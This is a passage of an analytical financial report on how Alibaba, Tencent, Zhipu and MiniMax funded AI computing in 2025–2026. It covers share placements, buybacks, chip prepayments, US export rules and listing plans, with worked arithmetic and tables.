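Supply problems may also explain the delay. Butler cites a *Financial Times* report that China's internet regulator had banned the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips the week before Wu's promise. Morningstar thought component shortages were one reason Alibaba was reluctant to forecast faster cloud growth. The two quarters of low spending would look the same whether Alibaba couldn't buy the chips it wanted or never meant to spend the money. The jump in spending that followed is evidence that it did mean to.

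### The August 2026 share sale

On the May call, a UBS analyst asked how investors should judge the return on AI spending that was draining cash. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, replied that Alibaba had a strong balance sheet and could raise money from the markets if it needed to. Alibaba (2026) reported the 44.7 billion yuan outflow for the June quarter on 20 August, and three days later the company agreed a share placement, a quick sale of new shares to selected investors.

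According to its announcement of the sale, Alibaba sold 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each. This raised HK$79.7 billion after costs, all of which the company said it would spend on AI. The new shares equalled 3.70% of those already in issue. Shareholders had no vote on the sale because the directors already had a general mandate to issue up to 10%.

Caixin Global's *Alibaba's $12 Billion Share Sale to Fund AI Push Sends Stock Lower* (2026) records the 8.5% fall the next day. (Its headline converts the sum as though it were in yuan; HK$80 billion is about US$10.2 billion.) Dilution, the shrinking of each existing share's claim on the company, explains very little of that fall. Existing holders ended up with a smaller share of a company that had HK$80 billion more in cash, and they lost only because the new shares were cheap. Taking Friday's Hong Kong close of HK$123.00, the arithmetic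 is:

(19.175 billion × 123.00 + 80.0 billion) / 19.885 billion = HK$122.63

On that basis, selling the new shares at a discount should have lowered the price by 0.3%. Instead, the company's market value fell by about HK$200 billion, two and a half times what the sale raised.

Some of the fall probably happened before the announcement. RTHK (2026), citing a term sheet, describes the sale price of HK$112.70 as 3.6% below Friday's close, but it is 8.4% below Friday's Hong Kong close of HK$123.00. A 3.6% discount implies a close of about HK$117, which would make sense if the term sheet meant Friday's later close in New York. In that case, the shares had already lost about 5% in New York before Alibaba announced the sale, and Monday's fall in response was nearer 4%.

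Even a 4% fall suggests that investors learned something unwelcome. They may have concluded that the AI programme would need more cash than they had assumed, or that managers did not think the shares were cheap. Investors still placed US$28 billion of orders for the new shares, while existing holders objected to the dilution, according to Dao Insights' *Alibaba asks shareholders to bankroll its AI shopping future*.

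The timing is more useful evidence of what drove the budget. A company that times its investment by its share price sells shares when they are expensive. Alibaba did something close to this in September 2025, when it borrowed US$3.17 billion interest-free because lenders could convert their bonds into shares at US$193.15 per New York share, or about HK$189 per Hong Kong share. Eleven months later it sold ordinary shares for HK$112.70, after a long fall in the price and straight after its largest quarterly outflow. It seems to have been raising money for a budget it had already chosen.

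Alibaba could have funded its spending from reserves for a while. At the end of September 2026 it had net cash (cash and liquid investments minus debt) of US$32.9 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*. Without the placement, it would have had about US$23 billion. Free cash outflows averaged 39.6 billion yuan a quarter over the latest two quarters. At that rate, they would total about US$41 billion by mid-2028, when Wu expects cash flow to turn positive. Alibaba could borrow the difference, but it is no longer clearly one of the cash-rich companies whose spending hardly depends on their share price. At the 20 November share price of HK$82.45, raising another HK$80 billion would require 970 million new shares, compared with 710 million in the placement.

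### Why the shares fell by 43%

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell from HK$141.77 at the end of 2025 to about HK$80.55 before the results of 19 November 2026. They lost 13% by 21 August, 8.5% on the day after the share sale and about 28% over the following three months. In Hong Kong dollars, the 8.5% drop accounts for about a sixth of the total decline. More than half came in the three months after it, mostly before the US chip rule existed.

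In 2025 Alibaba competed with Meituan and JD.com to deliver food and groceries within an hour, and that July it set aside 50 billion yuan for subsidies, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. In November, managers said they would increase AI spending and reduce delivery spending, so they were already treating the two as separate decisions.

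Alibaba reported that its free cash flow went from an inflow of 73.9 billion yuan to an outflow of 46.6 billion in the year to March 2026, a swing of 120.5 billion. Cash from operations fell by 87.3 billion, and capex, estimated by subtraction, rose by about 33 billion. Almost three-quarters of the deterioration came from operations, which include delivery subsidies. AI accounts for part of that operating decline, because Alibaba also pays for running models and promoting the Qwen app out of operating cash.

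This reversed between April and September 2026, when cash from operations was about 8 billion yuan higher than in the same six months of 2025 and capex was about 47 billion yuan higher. Alibaba's e-commerce division earned an adjusted operating profit of 38.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, up from 11.3 billion a year before, largely because delivery losses had shrunk. Instant delivery explains much of the weak cash flow in the year to March, but it doesn't explain well why the share price kept falling as the losses narrowed, unless investors had expected them to narrow faster.

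Weak online shopping fits the timing better. Customer management revenue, the advertising fees and commissions that merchants pay on Taobao and Tmall, grew by 10% in the September quarter of 2025. On a comparable basis, growth slowed to 8% in the March quarter of 2026 and 1% in the September quarter. (Reported revenue fell by 5%, because Alibaba had begun to deduct some merchant subsidies from it.) International e-commerce revenue fell by 8%. Xu had told analysts in May that Taobao and Tmall were the group's main source of operating cash and that this cash was very stable. A slowdown there makes the same AI budget harder to afford, so the effect of weak e-commerce is difficult to separate from worry about AI spending.

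The headline profit overstates what Alibaba had available to spend on chips. Net profit tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, but 凤凰网 points out that gains on investments and interest came to 73.3 billion. Adjusted profit, which excludes most such items, was 19.9 billion, about 25% below analysts' forecasts. AI laboratories and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan, three times the loss a year earlier and more than the cloud division's adjusted profit of 8.8 billion.

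The Hang Seng Tech index reached its low for the year on 20 November, so some of Alibaba's decline would have happened whatever it spent. If the index had fallen 20% since December and Alibaba's β were 1.2, the market would account for 24 of the 43 percentage points. The index's moves on two November days do not show how far it fell over the year.

Investors who welcomed Alibaba's plan in 2025 and May 2026 could reasonably find it much less attractive once it needed shareholders' money as well as retained profits and the shopping business had stopped growing. When Alibaba made the pledge, its existing business was producing tens of billions of yuan in free cash after capex, so investors could expect faster growth without an obvious cost. By May 2026 the cost was clear, and adjusted operating profit had fallen by 84%. KrASIA's *Alibaba's AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline*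 attributes the rise in the shares to the cloud business, whose revenue from outside customers had grown by 40%. Three months later, with capex at two and a half times the March quarter's level, Alibaba asked investors for more money.

### The US chip rules of November 2026

In mid-November, the US Department of Commerce released a rule that closed a gap in its export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to use them remotely by renting computing in data centres abroad. The department's export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way.

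According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to provide "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned customers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Alibaba published its results. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

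EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain data-centre access. TPP, or total processing performance, combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Alibaba's plans are far larger. Because Alibaba's parent company is Chinese, the rule affects both the data centres it runs abroad and those it rents.

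Wu said on the results call that computing policy had changed greatly across the world's regions. According to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, he said Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, and that capital spending might fall somewhat. (Gigawatts measure electricity demand, which the industry uses as a rough guide to computing capacity.) He expected cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% in the next financial year, then return to 50% or more in 2028.

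Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba will invest heavily to expand production of chips designed by T-Head, its own chip company, and expects them to supply most of its new AI computing after 2027. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports Wu as saying that the period of heaviest investment is passing, but TMTPost, 饶 and AlphaSense all place the peak in 2027 and 2028. Their version is more plausible given the plan to expand chip production. A lower total for 2032 is compatible with high spending in the next two years.

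The rule is close to a natural experiment because the US government restricted Alibaba's chip supply for reasons unrelated to its shareholders. If shareholder pressure determined the budget, Alibaba should have warned of cuts after the bad reception in August and offered to return the savings to shareholders. If chip supply was the constraint, it should have warned of cuts after the rule and spent the money on whatever chips it could still get.

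The second description fits better. Wu warned of cuts three days after the rule became public and said at the same time that Alibaba would invest more actively in domestic computing. Managers offered no new dividend or buyback plan on the call. In the September quarter Alibaba bought back only US$221 million of its shares, about a fiftieth of what it had just raised by selling new ones. It still had 487.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of the quarter. Wu also said customers wanted more computing than the market could supply.

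Alibaba's capex fell by about 25% between the June and September quarters, just after the one-day drop in its shares in August. The company attributed the decline to the timing of purchases. A shortage of money is an unlikely reason, since Alibaba had just raised HK$80 billion in a share sale. Chip orders also take long enough that most of the quarter's spending probably reflected decisions made before the sale.

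Other factors complicate this experiment, however. Chips were already scarce in May, when Wu said that limits on production could last three to five years and raised his spending forecast on the same call. Investors had meanwhile turned against the shares. Wu ranked margins below growth and market share in May, but in November, according to AlphaSense, managers promised to assess the expected return on future capex, keep AI investment disciplined and aim for positive free cash flow. An executive who wanted to spend less to calm shareholders would also find it more comfortable to blame an American rule than a falling share price. The best check is a comparison with private developers such as ByteDance, which faces the same rule but has no daily share price.

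### A message to investors or a response to customers

Several details suggest that the pledge was a message to investors. Alibaba announced a round number, with no breakdown by year or project, when investors were already excited about Chinese AI. The yearly average was close to what it was already spending. Alibaba later promised to spend more, but it did so at a product launch without giving an amount, and capital expenditure was lower in the next two quarters. This pattern is consistent with catering to investors, and announcing an investment costs much less than building a data centre.

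Alibaba may have meant the pledge partly or wholly for audiences other than investors. It came a week after Xi's meeting with business leaders, when Beijing would have welcomed a promise to invest heavily at home. A large public commitment also helps persuade cloud customers that their supplier will have capacity in two years. ByteDance, which is unlisted, could announce a big budget for the same reasons, so we can learn little from these reasons about the effect of listing.

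Customer demand is a better explanation for the spending than for the announcement. By September 2026, AI-related cloud revenue had more than doubled year on year for 13 consecutive quarters. In May Wu said that no AI chip in Alibaba's servers was idle and that many customers were waiting for access. As chief executive he has an obvious incentive to say this, but customers had also accepted a price increase for Alibaba's models, which would be harder to explain if the company had spare capacity. Most of the extra capital spending came after this surge in use, although Wu argues that in cloud computing the spending has to come first, and he expects to recover it within three years.

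The demand partly depends on the stock market, though. Alibaba's own businesses accounted for about 14 billion of the cloud division's 61 billion yuan of revenue in the September quarter, and the division's outside customers include AI laboratories. One of them, MiniMax, buys computing from Alibaba with money raised by selling shares. If investors stopped funding such companies, Alibaba would lose part of the demand that justifies its data centres.

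Alibaba kept spending far above its 2025 rate after the placement, even though investors had stopped responding favorably, and in November it told them that cash flow would stay negative until the second half of 2028. This is the strongest evidence against the theory that Alibaba was spending mainly to please shareholders, since it could easily have cut back then. Alibaba probably did have investors in mind when it made its 2025 announcements, but customers and chip supply seem to have determined how much it actually spent.

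Shareholders have more influence over how Alibaba pays for the next stage. Xu said in November that T-Head had filed confidentially for a separate stock market listing. If the listing goes ahead, Alibaba could fund chip production by selling shares in T-Head, a fast-growing chip designer, without issuing more of its own shares near their lowest price of the year.

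## Tencent's choice between buybacks and AI spending

While Alibaba was selling new shares to pay for computing, Tencent could free up money by buying back fewer of its own. Tencent said in March 2026 that it would do so, and then spent far more than it saved. Its shares fell sharply after its results in March and again in August, and its capital spending rose both times.

### Large buybacks and a restrained chip budget

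Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* shows that the company spent about 102.3 billion yuan on its own shares in 2024 and 73.2 billion in 2025. Its capex, which covers servers, data centres and offices, was 76.8 billion in 2024 and 79.2 billion in 2025. In 2024, Tencent spent a third more on buybacks than on capex. The buybacks reduced the average share count by 2% in 2025, so earnings per share grew a little faster than profit. Bloomberg's *Tencent to double AI spending after 13% growth* says the buybacks helped hold up the share price.

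Tencent's capex jumped to 36.6 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, then fell to 13.0 billion in the September quarter of 2025. That November, managers cut their full-year capex forecast and attributed this to the availability of AI chips, not a change of strategy, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes): Emphasizes AI, but Lowers Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2025) also attributes the fall mainly to supply chain changes. According to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*, managers added that Tencent had enough chips for its own products but not for all its cloud customers.

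Tencent certainly did not miss the capex forecast for lack of money. Lin's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* puts free cash flow at 182.6 billion yuan in 2025. Buybacks and dividends took about 111 billion of that, and net cash still grew by 30 billion. Parameter's *tencent stock gaming and ai propel earnings past wall street expectations* gives the capex forecast as a low-teens percentage of revenue, but the actual figure was 10.5%. Reaching 12% would have cost another 11 billion yuan, which Tencent could have paid without cancelling any buybacks.

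The chip explanation also fits what happened next, when Tencent's spending rose as chip supply did. In March 2026 James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that Tencent was leasing computing capacity, buying more Chinese chips and buying high-end imported ones, "which are now becoming available again".

But Alibaba faced the same export controls and spent 31.5 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025, more than twice as much as Tencent. Alibaba has more cloud customers to serve, which accounts for some of the gap, but the rest looks like Tencent's choice. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said in March that the company had first used AI to strengthen its existing businesses, such as games and advertising, so that it would be better able to invest in new products later.

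### The March 2026 announcement

On the results call of 18 March, Lau said that Tencent had spent 18 billion yuan in 2025 on Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and Yuanbao, its chatbot. He expected to more than double spending on these and other new AI products in 2026, to over 36 billion. This budget covers costs that reduce profit, so it differs from capex, and it excludes both the chips that Tencent rents to cloud customers and the AI features in its older products. The increase was smaller than it sounded, because Tencent had already spent 7 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of 28 billion.

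Tencent said on the same call that it would probably buy back less stock than in 2025, when it spent HK$80 billion on buybacks, to help fund AI. It proposed raising the dividend by 18%, to HK$5.30 a share, but the increase was worth only about HK$7 billion in total.

*Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (Zheng, 2026) reported that the shares closed 6.8% lower the next day, at HK$513, while the Hang Seng index lost 2%. Subtracting the index leaves an abnormal return of about −4.8 points, or roughly HK$240 billion of market value, which is three times the entire 2025 buyback. Smaller buybacks alone are therefore a poor explanation for the drop, especially as Tencent keeps the money until it spends it. Investors probably lowered their profit forecasts too.

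Accounts differ on what disappointed investors. Lin emphasises the cost of AI and the weaker payouts to shareholders while the new products were still unproven. Bloomberg reports that investors had rushed to buy the shares during the previous week, hoping that Tencent would profit from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users), and that executives then gave no concrete investment targets. Investors with the concerns Lin describes would have wanted Tencent to spend less, while those Bloomberg describes might have welcomed a bigger plan if it had been more specific.

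Analysts on the call also raised concerns on both sides. When one from UBS asked how the spending would affect profit margins, Mitchell said that revenue might grow faster than profit in 2026 and that managers were "very comfortable with that outcome". One from Morgan Stanley asked how a latecomer could expect to catch up, and Lau replied that he worried less about being late than about innovating too slowly.

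### Spending after the shares fell

Results in the table are in billions of yuan. Adjusted operating profit is Tencent's non-IFRS figure, which leaves out share-based pay and some other costs. Capex for the March 2026 quarter is the nine-month total minus capex for the two later quarters.

| Quarter ending | Capex | Free cash flow | Adjusted operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.0 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
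| December 2025 | 19.6 | 34.0 | 69.5 |
| March 2026 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 75.6 |
| June 2026 | 52.8 | −13.8 | 75.6 |
| September 2026 | 81.4 | −69.1 | 68.1 |

Analysts had expected Tencent's capex to be 32.1 billion yuan in the June quarter, according to 华尔街见闻's *腾讯Q2营收超预期，算力采购大幅推高资本开支，自由现金流转负* (2026), which attributes the pressure on the shares to how fast capex rose. Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) reports that the shares fell more than 5% on the morning of 13 August. It describes the negative free cash flow as the first since 2019, while 新浪财富汇's *腾讯Q2业绩电话会议* (2026) describes it as the first negative quarter since Tencent listed. Net profit had also missed forecasts, so capex may not explain the whole fall.

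In the following quarter, capex was 527% higher than a year earlier. The percentage is so high largely because the figure for September 2025 was unusually low. Capex was slightly more than double its level in the last quarter of 2024, before spending slumped.

Tencent's prepayments are better evidence than these increases that managers overruled the objections. Servers arrive months after a company orders them, and Lau said in March that Tencent had already ordered much more computing for the year, so the increases may reflect earlier decisions. Tencent paid suppliers about 51 billion yuan in advance between April and June and another 86 billion between July and September, all after the March fall. Some of this may have been due under contracts it had already signed, but a company anxious to calm its shareholders would be unlikely to pay so much so early.

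Managers cut some AI spending, though apparently in response to users. On the August call, Mitchell said Tencent had moved resources to WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, once it was clearly succeeding, and had given other new AI products lower priority (卫夕指北, *WorkBuddy存在感极强*, 2026). In November, Lau acknowledged that Yuanbao had fallen short of expectations and that Tencent had reduced spending on it (智东西, *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一*, 2026).

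### Where the cash went

Tencent reports two capex figures. Booked capex counts equipment and other assets when the company takes them onto its books, and paid capex counts the cash when it leaves. In the September quarter of 2025 Tencent booked 13.0 billion yuan but paid 20 billion, because it was still settling earlier bills, which suppliers typically gave it 60 days to pay. A year later it booked 81.4 billion and paid 65.1 billion.

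Prepayments are separate from both. Tencent pays them before it receives the computing, and counts them under operating cash flow instead of capex. 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) gives the breakdown for the September quarter of 2026, in billions of yuan.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations, after prepayments | 2.6 |
| Capex payments | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content | −4.6 |
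| Lease payments | −2.0 |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 |
| Prepayments for computing, added back | +86.0 |
| Free cash flow without prepayments | +16.9 |

Tencent published two versions of its free cash flow, which differed by 86 billion yuan. In one quarter, it paid more in advance for computing than Alibaba raised in its August share sale. Tencent's capex payments and prepayments totaled 151 billion yuan, nearly twice the capex figure in the headlines.

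The positive figure shows that games, advertising and the other businesses still generate enough cash to cover 65 billion yuan of capex in a quarter. But it is a misleading measure of what AI cost Tencent that quarter, because the prepayments bought computing that the company intends to use. Later quarters will look correspondingly better as Tencent receives computing it has already paid for.

The effect on the balance sheet was immediate. Tencent had net cash of 107.1 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and 58.2 billion in June 2026, but net debt of 13.7 billion by the end of September. The third-quarter decline was only about 3 billion yuan larger than that quarter's negative free cash flow, so Tencent can have spent little on buybacks unless it also sold investments or gained from exchange rates. It had spent 19.6 billion yuan on buybacks in the last quarter of 2025.

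### How Tencent presents the spending

Tencent now reports adjusted operating profit both with and without its new AI products. In the September quarter, profit fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan with them and rose 8% to 83.3 billion without them. The products reduced profit by 15.2 billion yuan, up from 10.5 billion in the June quarter. If they reduce it by as much in the December quarter, their cost for 2026 will pass 36 billion yuan even without counting the first three months. These figures subtract the products' revenue, so Tencent's actual spending is higher.

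Lau justified the separate figures in March by comparing the spending to capital expenditure or to buying stakes in other companies. He cited Tencent Cloud, which lost money for years, broke even in 2024 and made an adjusted operating profit of 5 billion yuan in 2025.

The split lets investors check his promise that growing earnings from the core businesses would pay for the new products. The published growth rates imply that profit excluding the new products was about 14 billion yuan higher in the June quarter than a year earlier, which more than covered the roughly 7 billion increase in their cost. In the September quarter, that profit rose by only about 6 billion while the cost rose by nearly 11 billion, so the promise did not hold.

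The split also helps Tencent present its results favorably to investors. Tencent decides which products count as new, and the list has grown from two in the 2025 figures to five. Its alternative measures of profit and free cash flow each leave out a cost that worries investors, and each turns a bad number into a good one. The alternative profit measure still includes some AI costs, such as the higher cost of running AI that helped reduce advertising's gross margin from 57% to 52% in a year.

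Stein's point about spending that outsiders cannot identify may explain why managers would want to do both. Because Tencent lists AI losses separately, shareholders can track them and are less likely to mistake them for a decline in games or advertising. This also makes it easier for managers to keep incurring the losses.

Managers' forecasts are harder to check. Mitchell said in November that capex payments would stay near their peak for the rest of 2026 and through 2027, then probably fall. He expected prepayments to decline sooner, and some to come back to Tencent. 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) and the English version, Yicai's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), treat capex payments and prepayments as the same thing, although one was 65.1 billion yuan in the September quarter and the other was 86.0 billion. The Beijing News's *腾讯：现金资本支出已经处于峰值水平，预计会开始回落*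 (2026) distinguishes them. It adds that managers told investors to follow capex payments to avoid double counting, which implies that some prepaid equipment appears in booked capex when it arrives.

If payments stay at 65 billion yuan a quarter until the end of 2027, they will total 325 billion over five quarters, four times Tencent's capex in 2025. If prepayments stop and the other businesses keep generating cash at the September rate, free cash flow would be about 68 billion yuan a year. A dividend like the latest one would take around 40 billion, leaving less than 30 billion for buybacks, compared with 73 billion in 2025. Buybacks probably won't return to their old level until 2028, unless Tencent borrows or sells investments to pay for them.

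Lau expects results to improve markedly in 2028, because the infrastructure will be in place, equipment should be cheaper and each chip should produce more. That is plausible for cash flow, but profit will take longer to recover because companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If Tencent's servers last five years, the September quarter's capex alone will reduce profit by about 4 billion yuan every quarter until 2031. Higher profit in 2028 therefore depends on AI revenue, for which managers gave no target. In November, WorkBuddy was earning at an annual rate of more than US$500 million (about 3.3 billion yuan), but Tencent's new AI products lost more than four times that amount in a single quarter.

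### How much power shareholders had

Shareholders had very little power over the size of Tencent's AI budget in 2026. They could lower the share price, but Tencent wasn't selling shares. Even after its net cash ran out, it could draw on large reserves, including stakes in listed companies worth 672.7 billion yuan at the end of 2025. If managers had been catering to the market, they should have slowed spending after March, or at least after August.

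Tencent's managers seem to have feared competitors more than they feared shareholders. In mid-November they told staff that embracing AI was a matter of life and death for the company, according to 定焦One's *腾讯不佛了* (2026). Managers at a private company could reach the same conclusion.

A low share price can still hurt Tencent by making it more expensive to pay staff. Its share awards cost 25.7 billion yuan in 2025, and when the price falls, it must give an AI researcher more shares or more cash to make an offer worth the same amount. Its reserves are also limited, and eight more quarters like the September quarter would use up about 550 billion yuan. If managers are wrong about prepayments, shareholders and lenders will gain influence they don't have now.

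Shareholders may also have influenced Tencent earlier, by rewarding buybacks and steady profits while it fell behind in AI. Lau conceded in March that the company was not a first mover in large language models and had to rebuild the Hunyuan team from scratch. Adjusted operating profit rose 18% in 2025, and a much larger AI research budget would have reduced that growth.

Tencent's accounts only partly support this view. Its biggest buybacks came in 2024, but capex also jumped to 36.6 billion yuan in a single quarter that year, so the buybacks did not prevent heavy investment. In 2025 it had cash to spare after paying for both. If investors did delay the shift, it was probably by making managers protect profit, which would have held back hiring, research and promotion more than chip purchases. The 18 billion yuan that Tencent spent on Hunyuan and Yuanbao in 2025 equalled about 6% of its adjusted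 operating profit. It could have spent twice as much on them that year and still reported higher profit than in 2024. Managers may have been reluctant to give up profit growth, or they may have seen no point in spending more until they had a better team and more chips.

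## How Zhipu and MiniMax turn a share price into computing power

Zhipu and MiniMax, unlike Tencent, lose money, so they pay for computing mainly by selling shares. Zhipu raised HK$4.9 billion after costs in its January listing and had spent about 94% of it by the end of June, according to *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), a notice it issued under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. On 9 July Zhipu sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion. MiniMax raised HK$16 billion the next day, on much worse terms.

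### The financing cycle

A loss-making developer sells shares, rents computing with the money and trains a new model. If investors like the model, the share price rises and the next sale brings in more money for fewer shares. If they don't, the opposite happens. New investors receive this fraction of the company:

f = K / (K + P × N)

K is the money raised, P is the price of each new share and N is the number of existing shares. Zhipu had 445.8 million existing shares in July and raised HK$31.4 billion by selling new ones at HK$1,588, which reduced its existing owners' stake in the company by 4.25%. At January's offer price of HK$116.20, raising the same sum would have reduced their stake by 38%. Zhipu sold fewer than half as many shares in July as in January but raised more than six times as much money.

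The new shares were 13% cheaper than the previous day's close of HK$1,825. Investors wanted more of them than Zhipu was selling, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*. Zhipu told shareholders that its strategy included "capturing favourable market windows", which is what Baker and his co-authors would expect of a company that depends on new shares.

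### MiniMax's July 2026 fundraising

MiniMax raised some of the money by selling shares immediately and borrowed the rest through convertible bonds. The terms come from MiniMax's *根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份* (2026), and the ownership figures from its completion notice, *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026).

| | Share placement | Convertible bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, before costs | HK$9.54 billion | HK$6.50 billion |
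| Price per new share | HK$268 | HK$335, if holders convert |
| Compared with the last close, HK$297.40 | 9.9% lower | 12.6% higher |
| New shares | 35.6 million | 19.4 million |
| Part of the company after full conversion | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The placement price was also 19.5% below the average close of the previous five days, because the shares had been falling fast. Hong Kong limits the discount to 20%, measured from the higher of the last close and that average. MiniMax therefore sold within HK$2 of the lowest price allowed under its general mandate.

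If MiniMax had raised the same money on the same relative terms when its shares were near their March peak of about HK$1,330, the placement price would have been about HK$1,199 and the conversion price about HK$1,498. MiniMax would have needed 12.3 million new shares instead of 55.0 million, or 3.8% of the enlarged company instead of 14.9%.

That comparison shows what the price fall cost, but MiniMax could not have sold new shares at the March price. Hong Kong generally bars a company from issuing more shares during its first six months on the exchange, and both start-ups sold almost as soon as that period ended. The March price also depended on the small supply of shares. At most about 16 million MiniMax shares, or 5% of the total, were then free to trade, so a placement of 8 million more would probably have pushed the price down.

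The bonds leave MiniMax exposed to its share price until they mature in 2027. Holders have a reason to convert if the shares trade above HK$335, which would let MiniMax keep the money, but they will want repayment if the shares stay below that. 华尔街见闻's *募资65亿 稀宇科技登陆离岸债市场* mentions both 2.75% annual interest and repayment at 102.75% of the original sum, whereas MiniMax describes the bonds as paying no interest. Most likely, holders receive the extra 2.75% once, at maturity, which would bring the total repayment to HK$6.68 billion.

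MiniMax plans to spend 80% of the July money by the end of 2027, leaving about HK$3.2 billion. To repay the bonds, it would have to draw on other reserves, borrow again or sell more shares at a low price. If the share price rose enough, it could avoid repaying them in cash. MiniMax can call the bonds in early if the shares trade at least 20% above the conversion price, or about HK$402, on 10 days out of 20. Holders would then do better to convert their bonds into shares than to take the cash.

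### Lock-up expiries and the split in share prices

A lock-up is a period in which early or large investors cannot sell their shares. Both companies' first lock-ups ended in the week of the July share sales. By then, Zhipu's shares had risen far above MiniMax's. The table combines prices from Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026), 钛媒体's *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了* and the companies' notices.

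| 2026 | Zhipu, HK$ | MiniMax, HK$ |
|---|---|---|
| January offer price | 116.20 | 165 |
| 29 May | 1,993 at the day's high | about 841 at the close |
| 12 June, close | 1,097 | 396 |
| 7 July, close | about 1,610 | 323.80 |
| Close on the day investors could first sell | 1,825 (8 July) | 297.40 (9 July) |
| July placement price | 1,588 | 268 |
| Highest price up to early July | 2,980, after 12 June | about 1,330, in March |

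Zhipu's shares rose 13% on the day its lock-up ended, and MiniMax's fell by nearly 18%. Much less of Zhipu became free to trade. Its 11 cornerstone investors held 5.76% of the company, while MiniMax's lock-up covered 44.85%, according to 钛媒体's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路*. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) puts the MiniMax figure at 150 million shares, which would be about 48%.

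The two companies' shareholders also had different reasons to sell. Investors with almost 70% of Zhipu's newly tradable shares had said they would keep them, though they were not bound to. Alibaba and the games company miHoYo had expressed similar support for MiniMax. But MiniMax's shareholders also included venture capital funds, which had paid far less than the market price and must eventually return money to their own investors.

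*MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026) reports that MiniMax announced its fundraising the next morning and its shares closed at HK$268.60. That was nearly 10% lower and almost exactly the placement price. The discounted share sale alone should have lowered the price by only about 1%. As with Alibaba's August placement, investors seem to have reacted to more than the dilution, though the unlocked shares were also pushing MiniMax's price down.

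The lock-ups cannot explain most of the valuation gap between the companies, because it opened months earlier. MiniMax was worth twice as much as Zhipu when it listed, but by the second week of July Zhipu was worth almost nine times as much as MiniMax. Their revenues were similar, and MiniMax had the smaller adjusted loss.

A change in investors' tastes fits the timing better. In January investors were excited about video generation and chat companions, which were MiniMax's strengths. From February they turned to coding tools and AI agents, where Zhipu was stronger. According to 钛媒体, JPMorgan reported on 2 July that US investors preferred Zhipu for its ability to raise prices and its access to capital, and that they worried about MiniMax's failed price increase and DeepSeek's low prices.

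The preference for a company with good access to capital is partly circular. Zhipu could raise money cheaply because investors valued its shares highly, and they valued the shares partly because it could raise money cheaply. JPMorgan called this a financing flywheel. A new model is supposed to support the share price, but its release can also give investors a reason to sell. MiniMax's shares closed 15.7% lower on 1 June, the day it released its M3 model.

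### The planned Shanghai listings

Both companies want a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. On 29 May, MiniMax hired CITIC Securities for "tutoring", in which a securities firm prepares a company and its directors for listing. Mainland China requires this before a company applies to list. *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* (Sun, 2026) reports that Zhipu announced on 1 June that it planned to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai.

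Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) attributes the listing plans to rising computing costs, continuing losses and the hope of a higher valuation on the mainland. When asked about profit, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said the main task was still to speed up development, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*.

The government then made listing easier. In June, the Shanghai exchange clarified how AI companies without much revenue yet could list, according to *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026). *China opens STAR Market pathway for AI model firms amid funding race* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the chairman of China's securities regulator also said the regulator would extend one of the STAR Market's listing standards to developers of large language models. Privately held rivals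 could use the same route, which threatened the scarcity of listed AI model developers that had supported Zhipu's and MiniMax's valuations.

A Shanghai listing might affect which chips the companies use. Sun thinks mainland investors favour "hard tech" and Chinese replacements for foreign technology, and expects Zhipu to emphasise Chinese computing hardware when it sells shares there. But a government official had already said in May that China would guide its AI developers towards domestic chips. If Zhipu buys more of them, it will be hard to tell whether investors or officials caused the change.

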